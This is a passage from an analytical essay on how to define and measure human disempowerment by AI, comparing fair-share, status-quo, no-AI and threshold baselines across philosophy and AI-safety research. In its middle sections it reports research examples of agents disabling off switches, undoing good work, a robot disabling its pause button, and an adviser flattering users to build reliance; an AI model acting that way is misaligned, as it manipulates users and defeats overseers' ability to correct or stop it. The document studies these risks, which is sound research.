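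Barnett's argument also depends on AI systems gaining power peacefully and lawfully. The reader doubted that "peacefully" and "lawfully" would mean much if humans had also lost their influence over the law and the use of force. Barnett replied that the rest of society could already easily kill any one of us and take our property, but we don't live in fear because the law protects us. The reader asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

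I think the chimpanzee comparison is more accurate, though it assumes that AI systems would have no reason to respect human law. A weak individual is safe partly because other people want the same protection for themselves. AI systems might likewise want secure property rights, but they could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Even if the law did protect people's lives and savings, it might not give them a say. Whether that leaves them disempowered depends on what they are owed. Protection without a say would satisfy Nozick, but not someone who thinks people are owed an equal share of influence.

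### When a dictator loses control

In a footnote, Bales observes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. He mostly sets aside how bad each would be. But he defines disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of its say over civilisation, and under that definition even the whims of a single dictator count as human influence.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people and 100 units of influence, a dictator holds 91 units and the 99 citizens share the other 9. An AI system then takes 90 units from the dictator and leaves the citizens' position unchanged. Measured against a status quo baseline, only the dictator has lost anything. On Bales's definition, humanity as a whole has lost most of its influence, since the human total has fallen from 100 units to 10. If everyone is owed 1 unit and the AI system is owed nothing, the dictator now has exactly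 a fair share, and the citizens are together 90 units short, as they were before.

If the citizens take those 90 units instead, everyone has 1 unit and nobody is disempowered. The dictator loses the same amount in both cases. Under a fair-share baseline, the cases differ only in what happens to the citizens.

A fair-share baseline can also show that people are disempowered without any earlier measurement of their influence. By this standard, people can remain disempowered while their influence grows. If the 99 citizens use AI to organise and their influence rises from 9 units to 20, they are still 79 units short of their fair share. A company could truthfully say that its product had empowered them, even though they were still disempowered.

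### Does disempowerment still explain what is wrong?

Suppose someone argues that a government should not replace elected councils with AI because this would disempower citizens. If "disempower" means leaving people with less influence than they are owed, the argument assumes what it is trying to show. Its only reason against the replacement is that citizens are owed a vote on local matters, and calling the loss of that vote "disempowerment" does not add another.

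Zimmerman made this objection to moralised accounts of coercion. Nozick had said that a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman pointed out that we would then have to decide whether capitalism is just before we could say whether it coerces workers, and by then nobody would care whether it does. He also thought moralised accounts get the explanation backwards. Coercion seems wrong because it makes people less free, so an account of it should start with freedom. One could likewise say that losing influence is bad because people can no longer affect what happens to them, and that this is why they are owed some influence.

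Zimmerman instead explained such cases without a moral baseline. As Kiener summarises it, an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation. For instance, someone might offer a badly paid job while stopping the applicant from finding work elsewhere. A slave owner also keeps the slave from something better, so we can object to the owner's proposal without first deciding what the slave is owed. This approach works well when somebody is actively keeping others from a better situation, but it is less useful for people who lack influence only because nobody has ever given them any.

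Wertheimer replied that a neutral definition of coercion would only postpone the moral argument, because we would still have to decide whether a coerced agreement should be binding. Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, offers a way to avoid circularity. On this account, an agreement is involuntary if the pressure on a person was strong enough and it was wrong to apply it. These tests are separate, so pressure cannot count as wrong merely because it is strong.

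An assessor of influence can separate the two steps in the same way, first measuring the influence people actually have, without moral terms, and then arguing for what they are owed on grounds that don't mention disempowerment. For example, one could argue that everyone should have an equal vote on the law because everyone has to obey it. Comparing the influence people have with what they are owed shows which groups fall short and by how much, which the moral argument alone could not. The objection still rules out citing the shortfall as an additional reason the situation is wrong.

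It is also easy to change the meaning of "disempower" halfway through an argument, a mistake Wertheimer warns about in debates on coercion. For example, someone might argue that AI will disempower people, that disempowering people is wrong, and that building AI is therefore wrong. The first step may be true if "disempower" means leaving people with less influence than they have today. The second is plausible only if it means leaving them with less than they are owed, because there is nothing wrong with a dictator losing power to voters.

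Leaving moral judgements out altogether also creates a problem. *Are Markets Coercive?* criticises the legal scholar Robert Hale's argument that property is coercive because the state helps owners keep others out. By the same logic, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. If we counted every power to refuse as a loss of influence for somebody else, laws against forced labour would disempower would-be slave owners. To explain why that loss should not count, we need some view of who is owed what.

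### Disagreement about shares

In the example of the AI company, the shortfall ranged from zero to 850 units even though everybody agreed about the facts. Wertheimer admits that moralised baselines are often controversial, and he designed the two-part test so that people with very different politics could use it. The test therefore cannot settle what anyone is owed. Even Nozick's theory leaves a great deal open, since he called the principles of just acquisition and transfer complicated and did not try to state them.

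One response is to look for cases where all the rival views of a fair share agree. They all imply that a slave is disempowered, but they may not agree about people without a vote. The minimal state that Nozick defends has no elections and works more like a company with clients, so on his view people who can't vote may still have everything they are owed. Rival views will probably agree only about the worst cases, while most disputes over AI concern milder ones, such as whether workers deserve a say in how their employer automates their jobs.

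A monitoring body could publish results for several accounts of what people are owed, as in the table. Readers could then see how much a verdict depends on which account is used, and someone who rejects equal shares could still use the other results.

### AI systems as claimants

The largest disagreement about shares may be over whether AI systems are owed any influence. In the earlier example, humans end up with 150 of the world's 1,000 units of resources, or 15 per cent. If only humans have a claim, they are owed all the resources and are 85 percentage points short. But if 8 billion people share the world with 72 billion AI systems, and each person and each system is owed an equal share, humans are owed 10 per cent and have more than their fair share.

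Equal shares work badly for beings that can copy themselves. With ten times as many AI systems, the human share would fall to about 1 per cent, so anyone with enough computers could reduce everyone else's fair share by running more copies. It is also unclear how to count AI systems. Bales notes that what looks like many systems might be many threads of one system.

If people are owed influence in proportion to how decisions affect them, AI systems have a claim only if things can go well or badly for them. Barnett thinks sentience is a more plausible moral boundary than the line between humans and AI. On that view, a weak system that can suffer may have a claim that a much more powerful system without feelings lacks. If people are owed enough influence to live as equals, AI systems might deserve protection from domination without humans needing any less protection. If people are owed whatever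 influence they have justly acquired, the main question is whether an AI system can own what it earns. If it can, humans who freely sell it their land have no grounds for complaint.

We accept that children will gain power at their parents' expense because we already believe that adults are owed independence. Barnett's comparison of AI systems to children therefore assumes that AI systems are owed something too, and someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the comparison.

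An AI system can also exercise influence on people's behalf without being owed it, as a lawyer does for a client. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI systems that share our goals could increase our effective control, and likens keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But adults, unlike a ten-year-old, may be owed that authority even if they use it badly. The influence remains theirs as long as they can direct the system and take their decisions back. Otherwise the system holds it, and whether people are disempowered depends on whether the system had any claim to it.

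## How formal measures of impact and power build in a baseline

Before anyone wrote a formula for human disempowerment, researchers were choosing baselines for the simpler problem of preventing a robot's unwanted side effects. A robot whose only goal is to cross a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path, because its goal gives the vase no value. Its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone, so some researchers proposed a general penalty for changing the world. To apply the penalty, they needed a baseline that defined what an unchanged world would look like.

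Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step, the AI agent receives

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d is the deviation and β sets how heavily it counts. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

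Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, a deviation measure that averages the agent's loss of ability to reach each possible state of the world. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. Both measures concern what the agent can do rather than how much influence humans have, but measures of human influence face much the same difficulties with the baseline.

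### Three baselines and the behaviour they reward

This research uses three main baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

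The starting-state baseline is a status quo baseline fixed at one date. The inaction baseline is a no-AI baseline for a single system. The stepwise inaction baseline resembles a world in which someone switches that system off today.

A starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to resist changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. The agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty for this, although it could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Similarly, an agent that had to keep everyone's influence at its starting level would have a reason to stop an election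 from shifting power.

An inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this offsetting. Similarly, an AI legal assistant might win tenants a seat on a housing board. If its penalty counted the tenants' added influence as a deviation, it would then have a reason to get them removed from the board.

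The stepwise baseline avoids both problems in these tests. The agent receives a penalty for each action only once, when it takes it, so it gains nothing by reversing the action later. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that treats states as less reachable the longer they take to reach.

| Baseline | Sushi gridworld | Vase gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase |
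| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. The agents that took the sushi or put the vase back scored 0. A penalty with the wrong baseline therefore caused bad behaviour that the agent with no penalty mostly avoided.

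The choice of deviation measure also affects what the agent does. An agent penalized only for irreversible losses did not put the vase back on the belt, even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had incurred no penalty that putting it back would remove.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five gridworlds. Their agent behaved well in all five with the stepwise baseline. It put the vase back with the inaction baseline, and it blocked a pallet on its way to a person with the starting-state baseline. They also found that if the penalty counts only losses of ability, an agent will disable its off switch, because staying on lets it do more. All these worlds are tiny, and most of the agents could simulate them perfectly. The experiments therefore show that the incentives exist, but not how strong they would be in a real system.

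### When doing nothing is a bad default

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road with a cup of coffee on board, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash and spill the coffee, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. A similar problem could arise when measuring an AI system's influence over people who depend on it. If the system ran a country's power grid and nobody else could, doing nothing would cause a blackout, and almost any treatment of its customers would look harmless by comparison.

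Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, extend this criticism to the ordinary inaction baseline. If an agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving, so never acting would also mean a crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for such tasks, but this takes time and is not always feasible.

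They also argue that offsetting is sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no incentive to do so. The inaction baseline does give it that incentive. Lindner and colleagues propose allowing an agent to undo the side effects of getting a task done, such as an open door, but not the results of the task, such as a rescued vase. Telling these apart would require a causal model of the task, and they leave open how to build one for tasks with no clear end point.

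Many environments are also chaotic, so even a small action can eventually change the weather. The world then differs greatly from one where the agent did nothing, whatever the agent does. A penalty on this difference stops the agent from acting at all if it is strong, and allows real damage if it is weak. One possible solution is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories. For disempowerment, this would mean estimating how likely people are to lose their right to vote with and without an AI system, rather than who would have won each election.

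In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss the faults of all three baselines. They reject the starting state because keeping the world unchanged seems undesirable. They think some short-term offsetting may be useful, but warn that reversing old changes could do severe harm, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. Restoring the influence people would have had without AI also raises this problem, since their old skills and institutions may be gone.

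### Choosing a default

Two papers from 2022 replace inaction with a default the assessor chooses. Both build on the counterfactual account of harm and use causal models, sets of equations that show how each variable in a situation depends on others.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action. To judge a drug, the default might be a placebo, and to judge a negligent doctor it might be standard clinical practice. The harm of an action is the expected value of

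max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is how well off the person is. The maximum means that cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero, so they cannot cancel out the harm in other cases.

Suppose that half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of patients who would have recovered on their own but are killed by it. Treatment 2 also saves 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for treatment 1, so both have a net benefit of 30 percentage points.

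The same distinction is useful for influence. A policy that gives 40 people a say and takes it from 10 has the same net effect as one that gives 30 people a say and takes it from nobody, so a measure of humanity's total influence would not distinguish them.

Changing the default changes who counts as harmed. Suppose the default is treatment 2 because it is standard practice, and that whether it would kill a patient is unrelated to how that patient would respond to treatment 1. Of the 20 per cent of patients who die under treatment 1, four-fifths would have lived under treatment 2. Treatment 1 therefore counts as harming 16 per cent of patients, whereas it harmed nobody when the default was no treatment.

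In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which will return $100 on average with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. If the default is to leave the investment alone, the trade can never harm her. But if the default is to cancel it and return her $80, the trade harms her whenever she ends up with less than $80, which happens about 38 per cent of the time. Under that second default, even leaving the investment alone would harm her 42 per cent of the time.

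In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead use a default utility, a benchmark number for how well off the person should be. An act harms someone if it leaves them below this default and if choosing that act rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would be allowed 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, less badly than the collision would have. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Suppose he is right, and being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.6 and the collision 0.2. The car harmed Bob if the default is 1, but not if it is 0.6, because he is then no worse off than the default, even though he could have avoided injury.

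Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it helps people identify disagreements they often have trouble stating. Suppose a hospital's AI system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family's default is what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital's is the result of the best available policy, which is to use the system. Applying the definition makes it clear that they disagree about the default, though it doesn't settle which default is right.

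An assessor could also use any of the baselines for influence as the default. The dictator who loses power to the citizens is harmed if the default is his present influence, but not if the default is an equal share. Either way, the assessor still has to show that a particular act caused the loss, and subtracting actual influence from a baseline cannot show that.

### Oberman's disempowerment index

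The index in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, measures what a person can achieve instead of what an AI agent can. The person consults an AI adviser that can only talk. In each round they do what it recommends with probability ε, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. This number ε is their reliance on the adviser, and it changes over time:

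next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the adviser's latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. For example, a driver who follows an assistant's directions may stop checking them, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

The disempowerment index at time t is

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V(t)]

Here x₀ is the person's situation at the start. V_alone(x₀) is the total value they could get from there without an adviser if they made the best choices, with later rounds counting for less. V(t) is the value they can expect from time t onwards, given the situation they have reached, their reliance at that point and the advice they are getting. E means the average over all the ways the relationship could have gone. Both values use the goals the person had at the start. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants.

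The index has three parts, which are easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented.

| What the person can attain | Value |
|---|---|
| Alone, from their situation at the outset | 100 |
| Alone, from their situation now | 90 |
| For certain now, whatever the adviser says | 60 |
| Now, given the advice they actually get | 85 |

The index is 100 − 85 = 15, and it has three parts. Displacement, 100 − 90 = 10, is the loss from ending up in a worse situation. The lost guarantee, 90 − 60 = 30, is the loss from relying on an adviser that could turn against them, assuming it gives the worst possible advice. The third part is a credit of 85 − 60 = 25 for advice that is better than the worst case. Together, these give 10 + 30 − 25 = 15.

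Displacement and the lost guarantee need different safeguards. A limit on reliance imposed from outside restricts how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but it does not prevent displacement. Oberman shows this with an example of an adviser that keeps steering someone towards a bad situation they can never leave. If the person's reliance on the adviser stays at 5 per cent, they have a 5 per cent chance of ending up there in each round, and a 92 per cent chance of being stuck there after 50 rounds.

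The credit can hide a large loss of control. Suppose an adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen. The person does as well as they would alone, so the index is zero, even if they follow the advice 90 per cent of the time. But the person could not resist if the adviser changed its behaviour. On one view of domination that Bales describes, the adviser could already be dominating them. I think the lost guarantee matters more than the total for a claim about influence, because the credit depends on the adviser staying helpful.

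Oberman's main example shows how the length of a relationship can change an adviser's behaviour. In each round the person chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, they would always choose the hard one. The adviser pushes them towards the easy task and is rewarded only for their approval. It can either answer plainly or send a flattering message that builds reliance. Flattery lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round, because it is slightly less useful, but it closes 1 per cent of the gap between the person's current reliance and complete reliance. People who rely on the adviser approve of it more, so if it flatters them in the first round, it gains 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before.

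If each session has 15 rounds and reliance then returns to zero, there are 14 later rounds in which to recover the cost. The gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

which is less than 0.1, so the best strategy for the adviser is never to flatter. With 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, and flattery pays.

The effect of that one extra round is small, since a single flattering message raises reliance to only 1 per cent. But without resets, the same adviser would flatter the person for 64 rounds, until their reliance passed 47 per cent. The value they could guarantee in each round would fall from 1 to about 0.53. A test of the adviser on its first day would find no reliance, and so no loss. The exact switch at 16 rounds depends on the chosen numbers, but more generally, the same system can be safe in short sessions and unsafe in long ones.

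### The person at the outset

The fixed baseline matters most once people have lost skill. Suppose someone could attain 100 units alone at the outset. After ten years with an AI adviser, they can attain 90 with its help but only 70 alone. They have lost 10 units relative to the fixed baseline of 100, but gained 20 relative to what they could now attain alone.

Updating the baseline would therefore make the adviser look better the more it had reduced the person's skill, as could happen with the colonoscopy tools. This is a good reason to keep the original person as the baseline. But a fixed baseline is less suitable if the person's skill would have changed anyway. Without an adviser, a 20-year-old might have become much better at the task, and an 80-year-old might have become worse.

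The more serious problem is that the model assumes people keep their original skill when they ignore the advice. If their skill decays, the model overstates what they can still guarantee, and the true loss is larger than the index. Oberman acknowledges that this decay would be a further loss, which neither a limit on reliance nor a regular reset would prevent. A reset can make someone stop following an adviser without restoring the skill they need to do without one.

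### Measuring human power without a baseline

Some researchers want AI systems to increase human power directly, which does not require a comparison with the past or with a world without AI. Heitzig and Potham (2026) design such an objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI system estimates how well a person could attain each of a wide range of goals they might have, allowing for human mistakes and other people's likely behavior. It therefore doesn't need information about what anyone actually wants.

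For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. Their individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all their possible goals, and ζ is a number greater than 1 that favours goals they can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means twice as many goals. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of attaining whichever of the eight they choose, they have 1 bit, the same as someone with two certain options.

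Fairness enters when the system combines the power of different people. Present aggregate power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers everyone and ξ, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly the measure protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people produce these results:

| Power of each person (bits) | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 50 | 1.0 |

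The first two pairs each have 6 bits in total, but the equal pair scores much higher. Raising the stronger person from 5 bits to 50 barely increases aggregate power, which can never exceed the weaker person's 1 bit.

Choosing ξ therefore involves a strong moral judgement. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for k others who also start with 1 bit can make up for it if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is 3 people when ξ = 2 and more than 8 billion when ξ = 33. They acknowledge that such strong protection may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

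The formula treats everyone alike and favours transfers from the strong to the weak, but unlike a fair-share baseline, it does not specify how much power anyone is owed. It can therefore rank two societies without identifying who is disempowered in either. P also depends on population size, so it can fall when nobody has lost power. If the number of people doubles and everyone keeps the same individual power, P falls by exactly 1 bit.

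The full objective, L, also combines power across future times and uncertain outcomes, giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The AI system tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but not always the highest, because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. The system compares only the futures it could bring about, and L does not refer to the past or to a world without AI. If people had already lost most of their influence, the system would have a reason to help them recover it, but L would not measure how much they had lost.

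A measure of human power that lacks a no-AI baseline also counts the help people get from the AI system. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable buttons for pausing and destroying it. In most cases, it lets people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. If it expects people to pause it often, or if they depend on it heavily, it may disable the pause button too. Compared with a world in which nobody built the robot, destroying it might not reduce human power at all. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as though it might stop working at any time.

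Using L as a constraint on a system that mainly pursues something else introduces a baseline again. Heitzig and Potham mention several such constraints. One requires L never to fall below its initial value, which is a status quo baseline fixed at the start. Another requires L never to decrease, so the baseline resets at each step. A third allows an action only if the expected future is at least as good as one in which aggregate power stays at its present level.

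Suppose a war the system did not cause reduces aggregate power from 10 bits to 6. If L must not fall below its initial value, the system may have no permissible action left, a risk that Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. If the system only has to maintain present power, it can continue to act, but from then on it has to preserve only 6 bits.

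## Definitions that use a fixed threshold instead of a comparison

A designer could also require the AI system never to let aggregate human power fall below a fixed minimum, such as 5 bits. After the war that cut this power from 10 bits to 6, the system could still act, and nobody would need to know how much power people had before the war. But in peacetime, the same rule would have let the system itself take away 5 of the 10 bits.

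A threshold definition of disempowerment works the same way. It replaces the baseline with a constant T, so a group is disempowered when

I(G, t) < T

An assessor has to measure influence only once, but has to decide where to put T.

### A minimum of influence or control

Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This phrase sets a minimum, without mentioning the past or a world without AI. The word "meaningfully" determines how high the minimum is.

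The paper defines that minimum in several ways. It describes absolute disempowerment in the economy mostly as people struggling to meet basic needs, but it also includes people who live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. These people have enough to live on, so they fall short only if the minimum includes some say in economic decisions. In the discussion of states, the minimum seems to include being able to deal with the law without an AI system's help. Many people already can't deal with tax law without an accountant, so that minimum would need careful wording. Kulveit and colleagues leave the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised to future research.

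Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count, and neither do goals that people reach by luck, such as winning the lottery. Humanity showed control in this sense when scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, then enforced the ban.

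This definition counts many losses, including some in which no AI system gains anything. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence may lose control of its cases, even though no AI system now controls them. A deadlocked parliament loses control without any AI involvement. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control in this sense, so they ask who has control and at what level. For example, a delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers.

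The meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" in this definition depends on the context. Landing on the Moon was not a plausible goal for most of history, but it was by the middle of the twentieth century. The standard therefore changes with people's abilities, which causes a problem when those abilities shrink. Suppose AI systems run every government, and people stop trying to change policy because they have no realistic chance of succeeding. If they take up gardening instead and reliably grow good vegetables, they are in control under a literal reading of the definition.

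Chin and colleagues would probably reject that verdict, because they describe the worst losses of control as closing off humanity's options and eroding its ability to set goals. But to show that options have closed, an assessor has to compare the options people have now with those they used to have or could have had.

### Permanence as a condition

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a second condition. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Humanity could meet both conditions even if people were numerous and rich. To keep meaningful influence, people don't have to supervise everything AI systems do, but they must be able to challenge important decisions and change the arrangements under which the systems operate. A country that lets AI run its power grid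 but could replace the system next year is therefore not disempowered.

The paper scores human agency from 0 to 1 but does not specify the score at which meaningful influence ends. It describes the score as "not a calibrated scale or a universal threshold". A separate quantity, Q, is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful agency if a particular hazardous process takes place.

A country can have a lower agency score than another but a higher Q. Suppose an AI system governs one country under emergency powers that expire in a year. Its people score 0.1 for agency, but Q is 95 per cent because the courts and the army will enforce the deadline. In another country people score 0.7, but Q is 40 per cent because the government keeps dismissing the officials who could run it without AI. An alarm set at 0.5 would go off only in the first country, although people in the second are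 much more likely to lose their influence for good.

Permanence is also hard to establish. If people have not regained their influence by 2100, that does not prove they never will. The paper recommends reporting such a result as a failure to recover by that date. To call the loss permanent, an assessor must explain why every realistic way of regaining influence would remain unavailable, so the verdict always depends partly on a forecast.

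The condition also excludes some very long losses of power. If AI systems governed the world for 150 years and then returned power to humans, several generations would have lived without a say in how they were governed, but humanity would not have been permanently disempowered. The condition is reasonable in research on existential risk, which is mainly about whether humanity keeps a future worth having, but it poorly describes what happened to those generations.

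### A fixed standard applied to conversations

Sharma and colleagues apply a fixed standard to individuals. They judge whether a person is situationally disempowered by how accurate the person's beliefs are and how well their judgements and actions fit their values, not by comparing the person with their past self.

Transcripts rarely show what users value, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers in the patient's own interest.

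The 1.5 million conversations in the sample took place from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three kinds of potential distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What may be distorted | Mild | Severe |
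|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three at the severe level, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 a day.

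These rates depend heavily on the threshold. About 1,100 conversations in the sample were rated severe for distorted beliefs, but Sharma and colleagues' closer analysis of this category drew on 7,200 rated moderate or severe. Counting moderate cases would therefore make the problem look at least six times as common. The classifier is also least reliable at telling adjacent levels apart. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart.

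The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as users regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and people with false beliefs usually don't know they have them. Users who had adopted a false belief gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

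Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. People also had more conversations about personal matters, but the rate rose within those topics too, so this can't fully explain the rise either. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have left feedback about mistakes, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

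None of these results shows whether users would have been better off without the AI. Suppose someone suspects that the neighbours are spying on them, and Claude agrees. Without Claude, they might have talked to a sceptical friend and dropped the idea, or found an online forum that encouraged it more. The transcript would be the same either way. The study also examines each conversation separately, so it cannot follow users before or after the conversation.

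The definition itself requires such a comparison, because it counts an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it moves a person further from the standard. Measuring that movement takes a starting point, and showing that the AI caused it takes a comparison group. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials and cite two existing trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. Those trials measured wellbeing, though, so they could miss people who felt fine while believing something false.

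### Badly off or worse off

Some philosophers also define harm without comparing people with their past. On the non-comparative account, which Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman have defended, a person suffers harm if and only if they are badly off. This account correctly counts the patient born with a painful condition as harmed, although that patient has never been better off. Replacing "badly off" with "lacking influence" gives a threshold definition of disempowerment.

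Unruh objects with the example of a professor who takes a drug that lowers their very high IQ by a few points. The professor is still very intelligent and so is not badly off, but the drug seems to have left them in a harmed state. Shiffrin seems willing to deny this in similar cases. In her view, a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars has merely lost a benefit. Unruh replies that this view departs from the ordinary use of the word "harm" and would require some other basis for compensating losses.

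Unruh's solution is to use both tests. If W is a person's welfare, T a fixed threshold and C a comparative baseline, the person suffers harm when

W < T or W < C

Unruh uses the person's earlier welfare for C. For influence, this combines a threshold with a status quo baseline. Suppose the threshold is 20 units:

| Group | Influence before | Influence now | Below the threshold? | Less than before? |
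|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 100 | 40 | No | Yes |
| Office clerks | 30 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects of a dictator | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Farm workers who organise using AI | 5 | 12 | Yes | No |

In Unruh's example, Cinderella has a terrible toothache until a fairy's potion removes most of the pain. She has benefited, but she is still in a harmed state because her tooth hurts. Similarly, AI has given the farm workers more influence, but they are still disempowered.

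Unruh warns against adding the two kinds of harm together. Suppose Ann's welfare falls from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her remaining 5 gives −5, which wrongly puts her level with Bob. The same mistake could occur in an index of disempowerment. The engineers have lost 60 units but are still 20 above the threshold, so their net score is 40. The dictator's subjects are 15 below the threshold and have lost nothing, so their score is 15. The engineers would look far more disempowered than the subjects, who have almost no say. An assessor should therefore report the two results separately.

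The comparative test can also account for how long a loss lasts, so that permanence makes a loss worse but isn't required for it to count. In a deliberately simple illustration, Unruh multiplies the size of a loss by its duration. Losing 50 units for 10 years then counts as 500, and a permanent loss of 5 units exceeds that after 100 years.

### Where to put the line

A threshold avoids disputes about which year to start from and what would have happened without AI. It also works well when losses can become irreversible. If people can regain lost influence while they have more than 20 units of it, but not once they fall below 20, they need to stay above 20, whatever brought them close to it. Chin and colleagues take a similar approach to individual skills. They think it is acceptable for people to lose some skills to AI as long as their overall capability stays above a certain threshold. For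 example, few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but this hardly matters when they can buy matches.

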